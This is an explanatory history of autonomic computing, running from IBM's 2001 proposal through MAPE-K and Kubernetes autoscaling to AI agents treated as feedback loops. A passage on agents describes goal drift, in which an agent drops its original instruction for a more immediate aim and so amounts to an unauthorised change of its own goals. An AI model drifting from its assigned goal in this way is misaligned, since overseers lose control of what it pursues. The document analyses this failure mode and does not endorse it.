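# Autonomic computing: self-managing computer systems from IBM's 2001 proposal to AI agents

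## What it means for a computer system to manage itself

Autonomic computing is the project of building computer systems that configure, tune, repair and defend themselves while people set the goals. IBM introduced the name in 2001, borrowing it from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), which set the field's research agenda, described systems "that can manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators", the people who install, run and repair computer systems. Large cloud providers later adopted much of the idea under other names, and engineers have more recently begun to give the same work to AI agents.

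In a computer system that manages itself, one piece of software usually adjusts another to achieve a goal that a person has chosen. It does this through a feedback loop.

### Four servers and a target

Suppose a shop's website runs on four identical servers. The administrator wants them to work at about 60% of capacity, which leaves room for a sudden rush without paying for too much idle hardware. One evening traffic climbs and the average load reaches 90%. A separate program reads the load at regular intervals and computes how many servers would bring it back to the target:

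4 × 90 / 60 = 6

The program requests two more servers. The total work has not changed (4 × 90 = 6 × 60 = 360), so each of the six servers now runs at 60%, and the program does nothing at the next reading. Late at night, the load on each server falls to 20%. The same calculation, 6 × 20 / 60, now gives two servers.

This is a feedback loop because the measured result of one correction determines the next. The glossary of IBM's *Autonomic Computing*, the October 2001 manifesto that launched the project, gives the thermostat as a simple example. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as u = K(r − y), where y is the measured output, r is the desired value, and K sets how strongly the correction u responds to the gap between them. The server rule serves the same purpose but uses a ratio instead of a difference.

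A timetable that adds two servers at six every evening has no such return path. Engineers call this an open loop, and it adds the same two servers even on a night when traffic triples. The direction of the correction also matters. If the rule were reversed, so that rising load removed a server, three machines would have to handle work that had already strained four, and the next reading would trigger another removal. This is positive feedback, which amplifies a deviation. Negative feedback, the useful kind, shrinks the deviation but can overshoot when corrections take effect slowly, so researchers came to study the stability of loops as a subject of its own.

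In standard terms, the four servers are the managed system, and the program that adjusts them is the autonomic manager. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, use "sensors" for the manager's sources of information and "effectors" for its means of action. On a web server, the sensors might report response time, disk use or memory use. An effector can make a coarse change, such as adding a machine to the cluster, or a fine one, such as changing a single configuration setting. The managed system can also be a database, a network, a stack of hard drives or a printer.

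*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) distinguishes the managed system, which provides what users want (in this example, web pages), from the managing system, which deals with how well the managed system does so. This separation often lets engineers add a manager to an existing system. Kephart and Chess thought the managed part would be essentially an ordinary system, with some adaptation so that the manager could monitor and control it. IBM's engineers later divided the manager's work into monitoring, analysing, planning and executing over shared knowledge, a cycle known as the MAPE-K loop.

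The arithmetic above comes from Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines. Its autoscaler applies the arithmetic to copies of a program instead of servers. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of measured to desired load, then rounds up. It runs this check every 15 seconds by default.

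Much of the autoscaler's remaining logic keeps the rule from overreacting. If the ratio is within 10% of one, the autoscaler doesn't change the number of copies, so four copies at 65% stay four, although the formula alone would give 4.33 and round up to five. When load drops, the autoscaler uses the highest number it computed in the past five minutes, which prevents it from deleting copies only to recreate them moments later. It is similarly cautious when readings are missing. If three of the four copies report 90% and the fourth reports nothing, the autoscaler counts the fourth as idle because the available readings call for more copies. This lowers the average to 67.5% and the resulting number of copies from six to five.

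People choose which quantity to measure, its target, and the minimum and maximum number of copies, and they can disable scaling in either direction. This setup doesn't guarantee that the shop's customers get their pages quickly. The Kubernetes documentation warns that when a copy contains several components, one can be heavily loaded while the combined figure looks acceptable, in which case the autoscaler adds no copies. The autoscaler acts only on the 60% target, which is a proxy for what the administrator wants.

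### Automatic, autonomic and autonomous

The distinction between these similar-looking words is useful, but researchers don't always keep to it. Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer (2024), in *Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 150 papers and found that researchers often used the names interchangeably or related them to one another in conflicting ways.

An automatic system follows a fixed script, like the six o'clock timetable. According to the engineering association IEEE, it performs correctly only when conditions match the scenario its programmers wrote down. An autonomic system regulates itself to meet a goal that somebody else has set, and the four-server manager is a small example. An autonomous system makes more of its own decisions. If it ran the shop, it might abandon the 60% target during a sale or move the whole site to a cheaper provider. Miadowicz and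 colleagues distinguish the last two mainly by purpose. Autonomic systems take over the upkeep of computing infrastructure so that people can get on with their own work, whereas autonomous systems aim at self-governance. The papers in the review disagree about whether self-governance excludes people. Some call a system autonomous only if it needs no human intervention, while others treat human involvement as pivotal for safety and security.

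The distinctions between these labels are blurry. The autoscaler's formula is a fixed script, but the autoscaler gets the second label because its action depends on a measurement and a target. IEEE treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and so does Antsaklis's *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*. Antsaklis measures autonomy by a system's ability to achieve goals under uncertainty and regards every autonomous system as a control system.

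A more useful test comes from Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, who ask what a system has the authority to change while it is running. They use the words differently, though. For them autonomy means acting without intervention under a fixed policy, so the autoscaler is already fully autonomous. What it lacks is agency, the authority to alter the policy. They distinguish five levels, which are easy to follow on the shop's servers:

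| Level | What the system may change | On the shop's website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: it executes a fixed policy | Applies the formula with a target of 60% |
| 2 | Its own parameters and memory | Learns from past evenings how strongly to react |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses, from a given set | Switches between adding servers and serving simpler pages |
| 4 | How its parts fit together | Inserts a traffic forecast before the scaling step |
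| 5 | Its goals | Replaces the 60% target with one for response time |

A person sets the goal at the first four levels, but at the fifth the system can revise the goal that a person would judge the system by.

Researchers have also disagreed about how little a system can do and still count as self-managing. Databases have long had a component that picks an efficient way to answer each query, which is self-management in a loose sense. Huebscher and McCann report a growing agreement to reserve "autonomic" for cases where such a choice changes with current conditions, for instance while the query is still running. Some researchers wanted to require at least two of IBM's four abilities, which were configuring, optimising, healing and protecting itself. The autoscaler alone would not meet that standard. Software engineering uses the term "self-adaptive system" to mean much the same as "self-managing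 system". Huebscher and McCann treat the two as synonyms, while Miadowicz and colleagues side with those who consider self-adaptation the broader idea.

### Forerunners before 2001

The theory of self-management predates self-managing computers. Cybernetics, named in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman", was the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made feedback central to it. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added a limit that applies to any manager. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, where variety is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. For example, a computer system might have eight kinds of fault, each needing its own remedy, since adding servers does not fix a full disk. If its manager has only two remedies, the faults have three bits of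 variety and the manager has one, so at least two bits, or four distinguishable outcomes, remain outside its control.

Ashby also described systems with two loops, a fast one that keeps conditions within limits and a slow one that revises the limits when the fast loop keeps failing. In the shop, the manager is the fast loop, and the slow loop is usually the administrator, who realizes after a bad week that the 60% figure was wrong and changes it.

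Engineers had meanwhile built self-correction into hardware and networks piece by piece. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that a circuit can use to find and correct a wrong bit. Redundant disks, known as RAID, let a storage system rebuild data after one disk fails. Internet routers pass packets along with little human direction. On mainframes, the large machines that banks and governments rely on, workload managers shift processor time between jobs to meet performance targets that operators set. IBM cited 99.999% availability for its mainframes, or roughly five minutes of downtime a year.

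Military and space research went further, because nobody could reach the equipment in time. In 1997 DARPA, the American defence research agency, began work on soldiers' radios that would relay messages through nearby radios and change frequency as conditions changed. The network was meant to support up to 10,000 devices with delays under 200 milliseconds. NASA gave its Mars Pathfinder and Deep Space 1 missions some capacity to manage themselves, since commands from Earth take too long to arrive. In another DARPA programme, in 2000, researchers attached probes and gauges to large software systems and fed the readings to an "adaptation engine" that planned changes. Huebscher and McCann, who recount these projects, consider this programme's aims close to IBM's. IBM added the goal of extending such control across whole networks of computers from different makers and owners.

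### Language models and agents as feedback loops

A language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and can write, reason and call software tools. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent similarly, as a model that uses tools to work towards goals "in a bounded loop". Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, adds that the model keeps running tools until a stopping condition is met.

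Suppose the shop now gives its website to an operations agent, which diagnoses, repairs or configures running services. The shop tells the agent to keep the checkout page's load time under two seconds, but the page is taking five. The agent runs a command to check server load and sees that it is 40%, so more servers would not help. It then searches the database log and finds that the database has run out of connections. It raises the connection limit and loads the page again, and it now takes 1.3 seconds. The website is the managed system and the agent is the manager. The agent's sensors are the command output, its effectors are the commands that change settings, and its goal is a load time under two seconds.

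Wang and colleagues make the correspondence exact. At step t the agent has a context c, the text the model reads before it acts. The model produces an action a, the outside world returns an observation o, and the next context combines all of these:

c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t))

The observation is the feedback signal. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Schluntz and Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who call it "ground truth" from the environment and say an agent needs it at every step to assess its progress.

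An agent differs from the autoscaler in ways that matter to anyone supervising it. The autoscaler's feedback is a number, while the agent's is text, such as an error message or a page of search results. The autoscaler always responds to the same readings with six servers, but an agent's action is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different commands. The feedback loop can also fail to close even when all its parts are working. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which a model repeats its earlier plan without taking in the result it has just received. The agent is then acting without feedback, like the six o'clock timetable. They also describe goal drift, in which intermediate results and error messages crowd out the original instruction over a long task and the agent begins to pursue a more immediate aim. In Eslami and Yu's scheme, this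 looks like an unauthorised change at the fifth level.

Kephart and Chess had already proposed viewing the elements of an autonomic system as software agents, and Huebscher and McCann thought that a textbook model of an intelligent agent had probably inspired IBM's loop. *The CASE Framework* (2026) traces this work from Wiener's period to current designs in which each language-model agent has a controlled variable and a setpoint, like the shop's load and its 60% target. The survey also finds that this work considers each agent's loop separately and does not explain what happens when several controlled agents interact.

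### What people keep

Kephart and Chess expected people to make fewer, higher-level decisions as they came to trust the technology more. A recurring question in the history of autonomic computing is what people must still specify, watch and be able to stop when a system manages itself.

The autoscaler's specification is a metric, a target and two limits, while an agent's is longer and vaguer. Macedo lists what a person should write down before leaving a coding agent to work alone: what starts it, its goal, how to verify the result, when to stop, and what it should remember between runs. Macedo considers verification the hard part, and examined how people handled it in fifty published specifications. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as whether a program exits without an error, 22% on a language model's judgement, and one on a human checkpoint. About a quarter did not define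 the states in which the work should end. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists writing down a purpose and checking the result against it as separate open research problems.

Even an autoscaler is harder to monitor than it looks, because its combined load figure can hide an overloaded component. Monitoring an agent is harder still, since the record of its work may run to thousands of steps. An administrator who disables the autoscaler still has a working website with the same number of servers it had at that moment. Stopping an agent halfway through a database repair may leave the database only partly changed, and someone then has to know enough to finish the repair.

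## IBM's proposal and the Kephart and Chess agenda, 2001 to 2003

Paul Horn, the director of IBM Research, made the company's public case for self-managing systems on 15 October 2001, at a conference for technology executives in Scottsdale, Arizona. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* (2001) reported that day that Horn had coined the term "autonomic computing". IBM also began sending out 75,000 copies of a 39-page manifesto by Horn and promised to fund 50 university research projects over the next three to five years. The numbers of copies and projects come from a New York Times article, preserved as *Using Humans as a Computer Model* in a mailing-list archive of the standards body OASIS.

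Horn had tried out the idea earlier in a talk to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard, almost certainly in March 2001. Kephart and Chess give that month in their 2003 article, and their IBM colleagues Ganek and Corbi give 8 March in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003). A calendar on the same page as the Academy's *Founders Awardee Remarks* (2000), printed months before the event, lists a regional meeting at Harvard on that day. IBM slides that Kephart showed in 2011 put the talk in October 2001, immediately before the manifesto, but they probably merge it with the Arizona speech.

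### Too complex to run by hand

Horn's argument in IBM's manifesto starts from the industry's success. Processors had become 10,000 times as powerful, storage had grown by a factor of 45,000, and communication was a million times as fast. Programmers used the extra capacity to write bigger programs. Some operating environments had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 people. Companies connected these systems to one another and to the internet. They relied on administrators to keep everything working, and Horn thought this would soon fail.

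Part of the problem was a shortage of workers. American employers already had hundreds of thousands of unfilled computing jobs, and Horn expected demand for skilled workers to more than double within six years. But he didn't think hiring would be enough even if the workers existed. A single server could have hundreds of configuration options, a company might have thousands of servers, and the best combination of settings could change within minutes or seconds, faster than anyone could find it. Faults were also becoming harder to trace as more programs depended on one another.

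Horn's favourite precedent was the telephone, and he wanted computing to be automated in the same way. AT&T began to automate its switchboards in the 1920s, and Horn printed a chart comparing the number of operators the United States needed with the number it would have needed without automation.

IBM had a commercial stake in autonomic computing. Its services business had been adding about 15,000 people a year for five years, and Horn told the New York Times, in the article that OASIS archived, that the only route to greater efficiency was to "take some of the people out". Ganek and Corbi offered further evidence for the diagnosis, but its quality was mixed. They cited data attributing about 40% of computer outages to operator error, which they blamed on complexity and the pressure to decide within seconds, not poor training. They also repeated a "commonly used number", nine dollars spent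 managing storage for every dollar spent buying it, from an executive at Fujitsu Softek, which sold storage-management software.

### The forecast of 200 million workers

Horn cited only "some estimates" for his forecast that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses online would require more than 200 million computing workers, close to the entire population of the United States. According to IBM's manifesto, the number of users might reach a billion within a decade, and eWeek's *Making a Computer Take Care of Itself* (2001) gave the forecast a ten-year timeframe.

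Horn's estimate works out at one worker for every five users, but employment has not grown nearly that much. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* (2024) counts 5.4 billion internet users in 2023, who would need more than a billion workers at that ratio. It counts only 32 million jobs in IT services in 2022, up from 8 million in 2000. A broader World Bank count, which PwC quotes, covers all of information and communications technology and rises from 37 million to 68 million over the same period. Even that is only about one worker for every 80 users.

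These counts are by industry, so they probably miss workers such as database administrators at hospitals or banks. Including them could raise the total considerably, but it would have to triple to reach 200 million. The world also now has more than five times as many users as the estimate assumed.

Horn was describing what would happen without new approaches, so the missing workers don't refute him. He wanted the prediction to fail, as the one about switchboard operators had. The labour needed per user fell steeply, but the figures don't show how much of that was due to self-managing systems and how much to other causes, such as large companies serving many more people with the same software. Horn's shorter-term forecast was also too high, if employment is a reasonable measure of demand. According to the World Bank, IT services jobs grew by 6.7% a year between 2000 and 2022, a rate at which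 the workforce doubles in about eleven years, not the six Horn forecast.

### The nervous system and the eight elements

Horn proposed hiding the complexity inside the hardware and software and automating its management. His model was the autonomic nervous system. A person who decides to run for a train does not have to work out how much faster to breathe or how much adrenaline to release. Horn also liked how the body's cells, organs and organ systems each regulate themselves and pass a problem to a higher level only when they cannot solve it. He hoped that customers would eventually think about their computers as rarely as they think about their heartbeat.

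The analogy describes the result he wanted but gives little guidance on how to get it. Kephart remarked in 2011 that nobody had applied the principles of the nervous system itself to the field. Evolution set the body's target temperature, but someone has to choose a computer's targets and may choose badly.

IBM's manifesto lists eight elements of an autonomic system:

| Element | What the system has to do |
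|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | Keep track of its parts, their condition and limits, and the resources it can borrow or lend |
| Configuration | Set itself up, and change its setup as conditions change |
| Optimisation | Keep looking for better ways to meet its goals |
| Healing | Recover from failures by bringing spare or underused parts into service |
| Protection | Detect viruses and intruders and resist them |
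| Knowledge of its surroundings | Adapt to neighbouring systems and to what the user is doing |
| Open standards | Work with equipment and programs from other makers |
| Hidden complexity | Have ready what users need without involving them in how |

IBM soon reduced the list to four: configuration, optimisation, healing and protection. These are the elements a product team can most easily build and sell as features. Open standards were harder, because they depended on IBM's competitors. Ganek and Corbi conceded in 2003 that the industry still had no accepted standard for sensors and effectors.

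Horn acknowledged that, paradoxically, engineers would have to build more complex systems to make computing simpler for users and administrators. Additional software would handle difficulties that administrators had dealt with themselves. This helps as long as the software works, but when it breaks, the person who repairs it has to understand both the original system and the software that manages it. Horn also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to optimise all the layers of a computing system together.

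Horn distinguished the project from artificial intelligence. IBM had built the chess computer Deep Blue, but he wrote that the industry did not need a better one, and the manifesto's glossary states that imitating human thought is not the main aim. Some of his examples are hard to reconcile with this distinction. He wanted a business owner to be able to tell a system, in ordinary language, to watch competitors and adjust prices and supplies wherever those competitors were winning. To do this, the system would have to judge what counts as winning and how far prices could fall before the owner objected.

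### Four properties and a failed upgrade

Horn had called on university researchers to join the work. In 2002 IBM set up an advisory board of academics and industry experts, who advised it on how to recruit them and recommended publishing a second, high-quality manifesto in a prominent place. This became *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, the cover feature of the magazine *Computer* in January 2003. Kephart and Chess, both researchers at IBM's Watson laboratory, built it around the four surviving elements and compared current practice with what they hoped for:

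| Property | In 2003 | With autonomic computing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-configuration | Staff install and connect products from many vendors, slowly and with frequent mistakes | Components set themselves up according to high-level policies, and the rest of the system adjusts |
| Self-optimisation | Staff set hundreds of parameters by hand, and each new release adds more | Components keep looking for ways to run faster or more cheaply |
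| Self-healing | A team may need weeks to find the cause of a problem | The system finds, diagnoses and repairs localised faults |
| Self-protection | Staff deal by hand with attacks and with failures that spread from part to part | The system defends itself and uses early warnings to head off wider failure |

Self-healing deals with a fault in one place, and self-protection handles attacks and spreading failures that are too large for local repairs. Kephart and Chess expected separate product teams to build the four properties at first, and the boundaries between them to blur later. The right-hand column describes their aim, and they reported no experiment to support it.

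Their worked example is an accounting system that upgrades itself. It checks for new versions of its components, decides the advertised features are worth having, and installs five new software modules. It then runs regression tests, which compare the new version's output with the old version's. Within minutes the tests find faulty output from three of the modules. In the article's illustration, an amount changes from $1102.98 in the old version to $102.98 in the new one.

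The system immediately reverts to the old version, then begins root-cause analysis, the search for the fault that set off the failure. A component called the problem determiner obtains a map of the dependencies between modules from a second component, which periodically probes the system to keep the map current. The map is useful because if three modules produce bad output, two of them may only be passing on errors from the third. The problem determiner combines the map with the log files, infers which module is at fault, and sends a report to a software developer, who corrects the module and makes it available for a future upgrade.

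A person still repairs the code, but the system has taken over diagnosing the fault and deciding when to install the new version and when to go back to the old one. Going back before diagnosing the fault is sensible, since customers get a working service without waiting for the diagnosis. But the example is favourable, because the old version is still available and its output shows what the right answer is. Restoring old software would not recall a payment that the new version had already sent. Kephart and Chess recognised part of this difficulty elsewhere in the article, where they warned that quick recovery would be hard for components that hold a lot of stored information.

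### Components that negotiate

The accounting example involves several components working together, and Kephart and Chess expected such interactions to matter at least as much as what each component did internally. Their basic unit was the autonomic element, which consists of one autonomic manager and whatever it manages. The manager controls the managed part and represents it to the outside. The managed part could be a disk drive, a database, a whole business or, at the largest scale, the global economy.

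Relationships between elements follow a life cycle. An element lists the services it can provide in a directory, where it also searches for suppliers of the services it needs. It negotiates terms with a supplier. Both sides then set aside the necessary resources, and each monitors whether the other keeps to the agreement. If one side breaks it, the other may claim a penalty, renegotiate or end the relationship.

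Unlike a component in ordinary software, which carries out any valid request it receives, an autonomic element provides a service only when doing so is consistent with its own goals. Suppose a storage element has agreed to answer a shop's checkout database within a few milliseconds. At the busiest hour of the evening, a reporting program requests ten years of sales records from the same element. Reading them out then would slow its responses to the checkout database beyond the agreed limit, so the element can decline the request or offer to run it after midnight.

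Kephart and Chess described several ways for elements to reach agreement. In the simplest, the provider must comply unless it lacks the resources, or it serves requests in order of arrival until it runs out of capacity. The provider can also post a price, in real or artificial money, which the customer accepts or rejects. In the most elaborate, many parties exchange offers over price, quality and priority, perhaps with an auctioneer. Kephart and Chess concluded that an autonomic system was a multi-agent system because its elements act independently, start their own requests and pursue goals. The term comes from AI research and means a group of interacting programs that each have their own aims.

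This design makes faults easier to work around but harder to trace. An element with a slow supplier can switch to another without diagnosing the problem, but the fault remains and can affect the next element that uses that supplier. An administrator who wants to explain a slowdown has to reconstruct a series of agreements between programs. Kephart and Chess admitted that methods for enforcing such agreements, or for turning them into plans of action, were still lacking.

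### When the goal is wrong

People would still supply the policies, meaning the goals and constraints that govern the system. Kephart and Chess warned, as Horn had not, that although self-management would make human error much rarer, it would "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people still made when they set the goals.

The four-server shop shows how. At 90% load and a target of 60%, the manager asks for six servers. If the administrator mistypes the target as 6%, the same formula gives

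4 × 90 / 6 = 60

and the manager requests sixty. It has made no mistake of its own. An administrator who was adding servers by hand would probably have stopped well before the sixtieth, and the manager removes exactly this chance to notice. If the company applies one policy to a hundred websites, the slip affects all of them. The 40% of outages that Ganek and Corbi traced to operators suggests how much there is to gain from taking people out of routine work. The price is that the remaining mistakes have a longer reach.

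Such mistakes are also hard to find, because a policy acts indirectly. The administrator sees sixty servers and a large bill, and has to trace them back through the manager's decisions to a missing zero. In a system of many negotiating elements, there would be many more decisions to trace.

Kephart and Chess concluded from this that people must specify goals correctly and that systems must behave reasonably when people have not. Specifying goals correctly is difficult because real goals conflict. The shop wants fast pages, low costs and no lost orders, and even the instruction "maximize utility" requires someone to specify how much money extra speed is worth. Kephart and Chess thought the solution lay partly in psychology, because an interface has to ask enough questions for people to express what they want without overwhelming them.

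For the second requirement, they proposed that systems check the goals they receive and guard against any that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the available resources. A target of 6% is implausible, and either a simple range check or a maximum of ten servers would catch it. A minimum of eight servers with a maximum of five is inconsistent. An instruction to save money by deleting all backups is dangerous, even though it is clear and easy to carry out. When resources run short, the system should explain the problem to its operators and offer alternatives.

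Checks of this kind catch goals that look wrong, but not a plausible goal that differs from what the administrator wanted, such as a target of 50% where 60% would have done, or a target for server load when customers are complaining about a slow database. Kephart and Chess proposed that, as a last resort if the protective measures failed, systems would fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". They did not explain where these notions would come from. Somebody would have to specify them too, and could get them wrong in the same way, a problem that has returned with AI agents.

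An attacker can also corrupt a goal deliberately. Kephart and Chess warned that anyone who altered or manipulated a high-level policy would gain far more leverage than in a conventional system, for the same reason that an honest mistake spreads further. Instead of breaking into a thousand servers one by one, an intruder could change one line of the security policy, and the managers would expose them all. An attacker could also give an element false information during a negotiation, without changing its policy. Kephart and Chess thought that defending against the "fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements" might require a new branch of computer security.

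### Behaviour that nobody specified

Even with correct goals and no attackers, a large group of elements can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of them. Kephart and Chess considered this emergent behaviour central to the scientific problem. It is hard to predict, and engineers must also solve the reverse problem of finding rules for the individual elements that will produce the behaviour they want from the whole system.

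Kephart and Chess knew of only a few early attempts to find local rules or goals that would produce a desired overall result. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute had studied cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update based on their neighbours. They used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate rules over many generations, to find local rules that produced a desired pattern across the whole grid. At NASA, David Wolpert and colleagues had studied how to give each agent its own goal so that agents pursuing those goals selfishly would meet an overall objective. Both methods fix the rules at design time, but an autonomic system has to cope with conditions that appear only once it is running.

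Learning made matters worse, because the established theory covered one learner in a fairly stable environment, while an autonomic element's environment consists largely of other elements that are also learning. For example, two managers might each be able to send their work to storage system A or B. Both observe that A is idle and move there. A slows down, so both move to B, and the cycle repeats, even though each manager is responding correctly to what it measures and nothing outside has changed. Kephart and Chess reported that there were no guarantees that such learners would settle down, virtually no major theorems, and only a handful of experiments, some of which had shown instability. Optimisation methods that assume a steady environment had failed badly in similar conditions.

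Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complicated as the real one, so they suggested running a new element alongside an established one that does the same job and comparing the two in live use.

### Handing over by stages

Because so many problems remained unsolved, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess proposed handing over control gradually. Automated functions would at first only collect information for administrators, and later suggest actions. Systems would make lower-level decisions and act on them only as trust grew.

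Ganek and Corbi turned this sequence into five levels of maturity, under the heading "An evolution, not a revolution". They wanted companies to improve the systems they already had without replacing everything. Unlike Eslami and Yu's later scale, which classifies systems by what they may change about themselves, this one concerns how the work is divided between the system and its staff:

| Level | What the system does | What the staff do | What the company measures |
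|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Each part produces its own data | Set up, watch and replace each part separately | Time taken to finish tasks and fix problems |
| 2. Managed | Tools gather the data onto fewer screens | Analyse the data and act | Availability, and time taken to close repair requests |
| 3. Predictive | Recognises patterns and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions | Performance of business systems, and return on investment |
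| 4. Adaptive | Takes the actions itself | Manage performance against service agreements | Response times from end to end, and efficient use of equipment |
| 5. Autonomic | Follows business policies | Watch business processes and alter the objectives | Success of the business |

The important change comes between levels three and four, when the system begins acting without staff approval. Ganek and Corbi expected companies to make this change as people became "more comfortable" with the system's advice. They gave no test of whether the advice was good enough to justify that comfort, such as a minimum share of correct recommendations. They also list a reduced dependency on deep skills as a benefit of level three, even though staff at that level must approve each action. A company that comes to depend less on those skills will have staff approving recommendations they are less and less able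 to judge.

The scale applies to parts of a company's equipment as well as the whole, which made it easy to announce progress. In March 2004, IBM's Ric Telford said that existing products could reach levels four and five "in certain parts of the IT infrastructure", according to Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals*. His example was a pair of IBM products that timed mainframe transactions and assigned more resources when they slowed down. This feedback loop acted without approval, but it handled only one kind of problem on one kind of machine. Horn had insisted in 2001 that automating individual parts would not be enough.

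Kephart and Chess ended by saying they believed engineers could achieve the whole vision "without magic and without fully solving the AI problem", given time and patience. They expected partial versions to be valuable long before anyone had solved the harder problems. Ganek and Corbi recount that Irving Wladawsky-Berger, whose server group at IBM had begun a self-management project called eLiza in April 2001, likewise told an audience that November that he did not mean "any far out AI project". This confidence is easiest to share for narrow tasks such as adding servers when transactions slow down, which takes a measurement and a rule. But Kephart and Chess also wanted elements that could judge whether an unfamiliar supplier was trustworthy, where they acknowledged "many unsolved fundamental problems", and systems that could recognise a dangerous goal when a person gave them one.

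## How the first systems turned goals into actions, 2003 to 2006

Kephart and Chess described what a self-managing system should achieve but left most of the mechanisms unspecified. In April 2003, three months after their article appeared, IBM published an architectural blueprint, a set of technical guidelines for building such systems from different suppliers' products. IBM wanted the specifications to be open so that other suppliers could build to them. The design centres on the MAPE-K loop, which became the standard pattern for self-managing systems, according to IEEE's *Autonomic Systems*.

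### One slow service, one turn of the loop

Fitting a manager with sensors and effectors was awkward in 2003 because every product had its own log files, commands and configuration files. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004) describes IBM's solution, a layer called a touchpoint that hides these differences behind a standard sensor and a standard effector. The manager can query the sensor for information, or the resource can send a notification unprompted. The effector usually carries commands from the manager, but a resource can also use it to request a change, such as more storage for a database that is running out of space.

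Suppose the shop promises that its product search will answer within two seconds, and one afternoon it takes 3.4. The monitoring stage receives this figure, along with the load on the search servers (92%) and on the database (30%). It combines the readings into a symptom, "slow search with busy servers", which is a pattern that somebody has recorded as a sign of trouble. The analysis stage checks the symptom against the two-second promise, looks up the likely cause and requests a change, in this case one more search server.

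The planning stage turns the request into ordered steps: reserve a spare machine, install the search program, check that the program responds, and then have the router send customers to the machine. If the router sent customers before the installation, they would reach a machine with no search program. The execution stage carries out the plan through the effectors. At the next reading, the search takes 1.6 seconds. The symptom is gone, so the manager does nothing.

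All four stages draw on the knowledge store. Telford (2004), in *Autonomic Computing in Action*, lists what people must put in the store before the manager can work: the symptoms, the treatable cause of each, the sensors and effectors of every resource, and the policies. In one of Telford's examples, an application server reports a missing program file. The monitor matches the message to a recorded symptom, an unmet dependency. The store links this symptom to a wrongly configured path, which the manager checks and corrects.

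A manager built this way can diagnose only problems that somebody has already described. IBM's symptom database was a file of text patterns to look for in log messages, each with a recommended remedy. If the shop's search had slowed down because a new release ran every query twice, the readings might have looked the same, and the manager would still have added a server. Customers would have got their results on time, but the shop would have paid for an extra machine, and its programmers would have had less reason to look for the fault.

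Analysis can also be a calculation. In a demonstration Telford presented, a forecaster predicted the load on a website, a performance model calculated how many servers the site would need, and a controller added servers during a surge and removed them afterwards.

The blueprint also allows managers to manage other managers. In Telford's storage example, the upper level's goal is to recover from a failure within 15 minutes, and the backup managers below it have to synchronise their log files every five minutes. Somebody has to know that a five-minute interval is short enough to meet the 15-minute goal. Chess, Segal and colleagues warned in *Unity*, an account of an IBM prototype, that there may be no natural or automatic way to break a high-level goal into goals for the next level down.

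### Agreements between components

MAPE-K describes the internal structure of a manager. In *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, White, Hanson and colleagues instead specified how components should interact, and set no requirements for their internals. Components may communicate only through published interfaces. If another program could change a component's settings directly, the component could not guarantee that it would keep its agreements.

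Replacing a failed supplier is easy when it stores no data. For a supplier that stores data, White and colleagues suggested keeping two mirrored copies and sending every transaction to both. If one copy fails, the component pauses its transactions, copies the data from the remaining one to a replacement and resumes. They admitted that this becomes impractical if copying takes a long time, so it is poorly suited to a large database.

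In this architecture, a component treats an administrator's order like any other request. It checks the sender's authority, and if a new policy would violate its existing agreements or policies, it must refuse the policy or propose an alternative. Whoever issues an order "may expect, but not assume" that the component will carry it out. This protects the shop against a careless instruction that would leave the checkout without enough storage, but in an emergency an administrator may have to find out which agreement is blocking a change before making it. The architecture also has an interface for pausing or shutting down a component, which requires the same check of authority.

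### Rules, goals and utility functions

White and colleagues allowed for three forms of policy, following a 2004 paper by Kephart and his IBM colleague William Walsh. The simplest is an action rule, such as "if the response time exceeds two seconds, increase the CPU share by 5%", where the CPU share is a program's portion of processor time. The manager only has to take a measurement and apply the rule, and an administrator can read the rule and predict what the manager will do.

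*Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, by Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, points out that whoever writes the rule needs an intimate knowledge of the system's low-level details. Extra processor time doesn't help a service that is waiting for its database, so the rule's writer has to foresee that case and write another rule for it. Rules can also conflict. If search and checkout share a busy processor and both are slow, each rule calls for another 5%, and neither determines which service should get it.

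A goal such as "response time must not exceed two seconds" leaves the method to the manager. The administrator no longer needs to know how the service works, but the manager needs a model or a planner to turn the goal into actions. Goals also divide states only into acceptable and unacceptable, so this one treats 0.3 and 1.9 seconds as equally good, and 2.1 and 20 seconds as equally bad. Walsh and colleagues note that a manager with a goal can therefore stop at any acceptable state, because the goal doesn't require it to find a better one.

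Treating goals as simply met or missed matters most when applications compete for servers. Chess and colleagues imagined two applications with one performance goal each. One serves an automated program that works correctly as long as the goal is met, and the other serves people waiting for web pages. If there are enough servers to meet both goals, the owner would want the spare capacity to go to the people, but the goals provide no basis for that choice. They also provide no basis for dividing the servers when there are so few that both applications will miss their goals.

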